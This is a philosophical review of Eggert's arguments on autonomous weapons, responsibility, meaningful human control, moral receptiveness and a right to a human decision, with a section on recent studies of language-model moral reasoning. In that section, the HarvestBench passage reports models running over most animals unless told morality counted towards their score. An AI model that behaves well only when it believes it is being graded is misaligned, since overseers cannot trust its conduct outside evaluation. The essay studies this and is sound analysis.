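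The proposal requires an account of when the operator has to press the button. Eggert thinks the laws of war can't fully provide one because they permit too much. The proposal also requires that pressing the button can make a difference, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If the drone identifies its target and fires within half a second, the operator has no real chance to stop it, and blaming her is as unfair as blaming Sparrow's commander. Giving her enough time means slowing the drone down, but speed is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons. Eggert therefore suspects that ensuring people can intervene may rule out autonomy altogether. She notes that even people who oppose autonomy tend to make an exception for missile defence, where speed is essential.

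The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues separately for keeping people involved because they can change their minds. A soldier can refuse to kill, whereas an autonomous weapon will kill once it has picked a human target. Eggert's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile launch to be a false alarm and disobeyed orders, probably preventing a nuclear war.

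Whether human control rules out autonomy depends partly on the definition of autonomy. The definition Eggert adopts doesn't exclude weapons that a human supervises and can override, so a slow weapon with an attentive supervisor could be autonomous and still leave someone responsible for failing to stop it. Control and autonomy inevitably conflict when a weapon is too fast to supervise or loses contact with its operators.

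Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, takes roughly this position. He would prohibit weapons that operate with no human able to intervene, but thinks some supervised ones may be acceptable under restrictive conditions. He also suggests that collective responsibility can help address the responsibility gap. This seems most useful where designers, commanders and operators each contributed to something they should have prevented together. If they all did what they should have, it is harder to see what they are collectively to blame for.

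### Control before launch

Some writers think people can control a weapon without being able to stop it. Merel Ekelhof points out that long before an attack, people set its objectives, specify how to select targets, estimate the harm to civilians and impose limits on the operation. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard hold that a weapon can be fully autonomous and yet "deployed under some form of meaningful human control", which people can exercise by deciding, for example, whether to deploy it and which tasks to give it.

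Eggert replies that human control before launch doesn't show that control afterwards is unnecessary. A programmer may tell a weapon to attack enemy soldiers, but the weapon later selects which soldier to attack, and why it selected that one may never be clear. She also accuses Taddeo and Blanchard of assuming their conclusion, because they define autonomy so that it is compatible with control. If the two are incompatible, she says, people who demand meaningful human control are asking for a ban on autonomous weapons, and perhaps they should say so.

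Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Eggert on responsibility. The closest is Wood (2026), who does not cite her but defends control before launch at length in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He agrees that requiring real-time control amounts to a ban, which he calls a "ban in disguise", and rejects the requirement. Suppose a weapon recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations, but can't distinguish a tank from a bulldozer. A commander can keep it away from farmland and building sites, launch it at night when farmers are at home, and set it to switch itself off after an hour. If the commander understands the weapon and restricts it sensibly, Wood argues, it carries out the commander's will, just as a thermostat does for the person who set it. Wood (2024) had already argued that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and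 everything that follows.

Wood's argument shows that Eggert's proposal is too narrow. If a commander launches an anti-tank weapon beside a busy building site and it kills a bulldozer driver, the commander is responsible for the death because they launched the weapon, whether or not anyone could have called it off later.

Wood's argument is less successful in the hard cases. Wood says that a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun, though not where the bullets land. The man is responsible because firing blindly is reckless, but a commander who took every precaution wasn't reckless. Wood has a better comparison for such a commander. A soldier throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters, knowing that civilians may be inside. If civilians die, the soldier can answer for having taken that risk, even if it was reasonable and no court would convict. The commander could answer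 for launching the weapon in the same way. This wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a trial, but nobody demands a trial every time a soldier throws a grenade.

Wood's examples favor his argument, because limits on time and place work well when the targets are tanks in open country but much less well when they are fighters in a crowded town. Eggert is mainly concerned with weapons that target people. Wood also assumes that the people who deploy the weapons act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

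Wood warns that control can be weakest where a human seems most involved, as when military software recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. If that person trusts the software more than their own judgment, Wood argues, they no longer have meaningful control, even though they approve every strike. In the chapter after Eggert's in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Simpson similarly thinks that gaps in blameworthiness can arise even when a human authorises the attack, and that AI may give commanders brilliant advice that nobody could have predicted.

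Suppose an officer approves a strike on a building that the software lists as a barracks, but the intelligence is out of date and the building is now a school. This case falls outside Eggert's definition of autonomised harming because a person made the final decision. People could still dispute whether the officer, the analysts or the software's makers are responsible for the deaths.

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that policies for these weapons need to distinguish the different ways people can control them. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where she works, quotes her as saying that governance can't be effective unless people are explicit about why they want humans involved. Eggert also presses the question of why humans should be involved, and the answer affects what the operator needs. Someone whose job is to prevent wrongful deaths needs information,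 time and the authority to refuse. An army that wants only a person to blame could withhold all three, but then blaming the operator would be unfair.

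## Moral understanding and the right to a human decision

Another reason to involve a human is that a human can understand what is at stake. A weapon programmed not to fire at anyone waving a white flag would spare a surrendering soldier without understanding that he has a right to live. Eggert thinks this lack of understanding may count against delegating a decision even when the machine decides correctly.

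### The moral room

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person looks up the symbols and passes back the answers the rulebook prescribes. The answers are so good that the people outside think the person speaks Chinese. Mahi Hardalupas adapted this into a "moral room", where the questions are moral problems and the rulebook contains moral rules. The moral room is a model for machines built to act as though they had duties, such as a weapon that behaves as though it knew civilians have a right not to be killed.

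Eggert's objection to such machines applies even if the rulebook is good. She thinks complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires, while aware of the alternatives one is rejecting. A machine in the moral room might do the right thing, but not for the right reasons.

She also thinks some decisions should be difficult. In *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must choose which of her two children will be killed. Whatever she does, she fails someone she ought to save, and a person who felt no anguish about this would have failed to understand part of the situation. A rule could determine which child to pick, but following it wouldn't require anyone to notice the loss.

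According to Eggert, machines lack moral receptiveness, which has three parts. When a car speeds towards a military checkpoint, a morally receptive soldier perceives that the driver may be a frightened parent with a right not to be shot. The soldier can also reason about how to weigh that right against the danger to the other soldiers, even if no training exercise covered such a case. Finally, the soldier wants to get the decision right and is troubled by the possibility of getting it wrong.

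### Entrusting moral judgements to those who care

Eggert argues that we owe it to one another, as far as we can, to entrust moral judgements only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. She thinks this is why we wouldn't appoint psychopaths as criminal judges, and why parents have a duty to raise children who can reason and feel compassion. Since engineers now create agents too, she thinks there is a similar duty to create responsible ones. Giving a moral decision to a machine that can't want to do right may therefore be a wrong distinct from any harm the machine causes.

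An obvious objection is that many people lack moral receptiveness, yet we let them make serious decisions. Eggert replies that this has no bearing on machines and only means that we shouldn't trust every human with high-stakes moral decisions either.

The reply is fair, but it commits Eggert to a demanding standard for people. Armies don't test conscripts for compassion before arming them. She could answer that nearly all conscripts have the capacity to care about doing right, even if fear stops them from using it.

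Her comparison with the psychopathic judge is harder to assess, because one reason not to appoint a psychopath is that he would probably decide badly. Many people would still object to a psychopath whose sentences had always matched those of the best judge in the country, which supports Eggert. But few defendants would prefer a conscientious judge who often got sentences badly wrong. Eggert can accept this, since she treats the lack of moral receptiveness as one reason against delegation, which other reasons may outweigh. She doesn't say how much weight it has against saving lives. If an army could save six civilians by sending machines, letting the civilians die so that someone with scruples makes the decision to kill would seem as odd as letting them die so that someone is accountable.

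### Evidence from language models

Eggert made these claims in 2023 about the AI systems of that time, mainly narrow ones. She wrote that existing systems could not assess whether causing a harm was right or wrong. She also doubted that programmers could code the difference between turning the trolley and pushing someone off the footbridge, or that a machine could learn it from data. Research on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, has since made some of this out of date.

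In an experiment reported in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about 65% of participants thought it appropriate to sacrifice one person by turning the trolley, but only 27% thought it appropriate to do so by pushing the person. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) put the same cases to four older OpenAI models. When he described the cases in full, GPT-4o always approved of turning the trolley and never approved of pushing the person. So a machine can learn from data to distinguish the two cases, at least in its answers.

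These cases are so famous that the model may have absorbed the usual verdicts. The answers of some models also depended heavily on wording. Another model, o3-mini, endorsed pushing 71% of the time when Himmelreich described the footbridge problem, but only 2% of the time when he just named it, mostly because it refused to answer. Newer models seem more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five of them 100 dilemmas, including ten that appeared in two wordings. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten.

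Less familiar cases give better evidence about whether models perceive moral features. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 1,000 short moral stories and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added distractions, such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat, and asked again. The models often listed more or fewer features, but the content stayed much the same. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a model's two lists was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists about unrelated stories. The researchers point out that a model giving the same bland list every time would also pass this test, and that analysing a story is different from acting well.

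Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, studied reasoning as well as perception. Lazar is the philosopher of war whose work on revisionism was discussed earlier, and he also worked on the study with the distracting details. In an earlier benchmark, philosophers listed the points a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and even leading models' answers covered only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves. Three leading models' lists captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, and models generally added many relevant points the philosophers had left out. Much smaller models did almost as well, however, so listing considerations may be an easy test. Weighing them is harder to measure, and Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

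The moral room raised the same question. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues call it the "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Madur's results give some grounds for the worry. Turning on a model's extended reasoning changed its verdict in 1% to 9% of the dilemmas, but changed the ethical theory it named in 9% to 19%, so the theory may not be what produces the verdict.

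None of these studies tests whether a model wants to get a decision right. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) uses the term "moral motivation" for something easier to measure, the consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs. A machine in the moral room could be perfectly consistent in this sense without caring about anything.

The closest evidence comes from *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a farming game in which nine models drove tractors to collect corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually used 2 units from a supply of about 200. Six of the models used extended reasoning. When the instructions said that morality would count towards the score, without mentioning animals, five of those six ran over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. When the instructions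 didn't mention morality, all six ran over more than 84%.

The experiment shows that good behaviour can depend on a line in the instructions, but it can't show whether a model has desires at all. A driver who spared pigs only when someone was grading her morality would not seem to care much about pigs. But plenty of kind people run over pedestrians in video games, and the models may have treated this as a game, although the instructions told them to act as though it were real.

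So Eggert's claims about perceiving and reasoning now look doubtful for language models, though not for the software in a missile. Her claim about wanting to do right still stands, partly because nobody knows how to test it.

### Dignity

Campaigners often express the worry that machines lack moral understanding in terms of dignity. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that machines cannot understand the value of a life or the significance of its loss, so letting them decide who dies deprives people of their dignity. Eggert discusses this argument in her chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*.

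Leveringhaus defends human involvement because soldiers can change their minds, but he is sceptical about the appeal to dignity. Even when nobody knows why a weapon picked one enemy soldier over another, the victim dies because he is an enemy soldier, which is also why a human would have shot him. Leveringhaus concludes that the weapon, like other weapons, threatens dignity only if someone aims it at civilians or it causes excessive harm. He also doubts that human soldiers can appreciate the value of life during battle.

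Eggert replies that humans at least have the capacity to appreciate it, whether or not they use that capacity. And even if soldiers often violate dignity when they kill, replacing them with machines might only replace one kind of violation with another.

But Eggert also denies that human control would solve the problem. Robots don't panic or take revenge, while a sadist may fully understand the value of another person's life and enjoy taking it for that reason. Understanding is therefore not enough, and Eggert suggests that people may really want the killer to have empathy, or the capacity for guilt and regret. She holds that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines may violate dignity, but that leaving them to humans doesn't guarantee respect for it. If AI made attacks precise enough to save many lives, dignity might even count in favour of using the machines.

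It is also unclear how much the killer's state of mind matters to the victim. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates may never think about the people who live there. The crew is capable of thinking about them and of feeling regret afterwards, but that capacity seems to do little for the dignity of the people being shelled. Either much of ordinary warfare violates dignity in the same way, or the argument needs more than the involvement of a human who is capable of regret.

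### From sentencing to recycling

Moral receptiveness matters outside war too, but not everywhere. Eggert thinks people's interest in having a fellow human decide might be decisive in criminal sentencing, but that it gives no reason to keep humans sorting recycling. She leaves open where else it matters, but suggests that the most important cases involve judgements about what is just, or a sacrifice of someone's rights.

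Many public decisions fall between these two. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq thinks machines can plausibly take over decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare, hiring and bail. He retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

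Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a computer-generated risk score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

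### Grounds for a right to a human decision

In a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, Eggert asked what could justify a right to a human decision. She returned to the subject that December in a lecture listed in OxTalks' *Ethics, AI, and the "right to a human decision"* (2024). The abstracts give her conclusions but little of the argument behind them. The February abstract, published by Magdalen College (2024), lists three possible grounds for the right.

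One argument for a right to a human decision appeals to dignity. On this view, a machine that refused Taylor housing would have treated her disrespectfully even if its assessment of her was correct. Another appeals to the desire to be judged by someone who can grasp moral reasons and explain them. The last is that human decisions may be part of certain democratic values and may help people exercise those values.

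Eggert doesn't choose between these grounds in the abstract. She says justifying the right is surprisingly complicated but not impossible, and that the right may give us "considerably more than we bargained for". For example, if Taylor has a right to a decision-maker who can grasp and explain moral reasons, she may also have a complaint against an exhausted official who only ticks boxes. Eggert adds that broader principles of justice, which can't be reduced to individual rights, may often do more to achieve what people want from the right.

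One argument for a right to a human decision is that people want a judge who can explain moral reasons. This argument is more vulnerable to progress in AI than the others, because language models already produce such explanations. A defender of the right could insist that the explanation must be the real reason for the decision, but human judges don't always meet that standard either.

Huq is more sceptical than Eggert of a right to a human decision. He considers whether it could rest on the accuracy of decisions, on people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, on the quality of the state's reasoning, or on wider harms to society, and concludes that none of these justifies a general right. To deal with unfair procedures, invasions of privacy and discrimination, he would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

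Huq and Eggert both think the right to a human decision may be the wrong solution. Huq would replace it with another individual right, while Eggert looks to principles about how a society should be arranged. Taylor's case shows why Huq's proposal may not be enough. A tool can be well calibrated across thousands of applicants and still be wrong about one of them, who then needs somebody to listen to her. A human could do that on appeal, after a machine has made the first decision. Huq thinks the debate is really about when humans should be involved, because people also design these tools and choose their data.

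### What people may want to decide for themselves

In *Community Perspective*, a Schmidt Sciences interview for the AI2050 fellowship programme, Eggert distinguishes two ways to defend a right to a human decision. One appeals to its consequences, such as accountability or giving people a chance to argue their own case. The other appeals to what people are, perhaps the kind of beings about whom another person with certain capacities should make certain decisions. She doesn't say which defence she prefers. The choice matters because a better machine could remove the first justification but not the second.

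She also thinks some things, such as self-government and writing wedding vows, may be worth doing ourselves even if AI could do them better. This concern is different from Taylor's need for protection from a bad decision about her. A couple who let a chatbot write their vows may get better vows and still lose something by not writing them.

Eggert objects to treating AI's growing role as inevitable, and says that democratic citizens should get to decide what AI is used for. But they may decide badly. Huq describes how officials in Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes after residents pressured them. The officials went back to relying on human judgement and found far fewer defective pipes. Finding pipes looks more like sorting recycling than like sentencing, so moral receptiveness gives little reason to prefer the human method. If the residents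 had a good reason to reject the tool, it was that they wanted a say in how the city chose which pipes to dig up.
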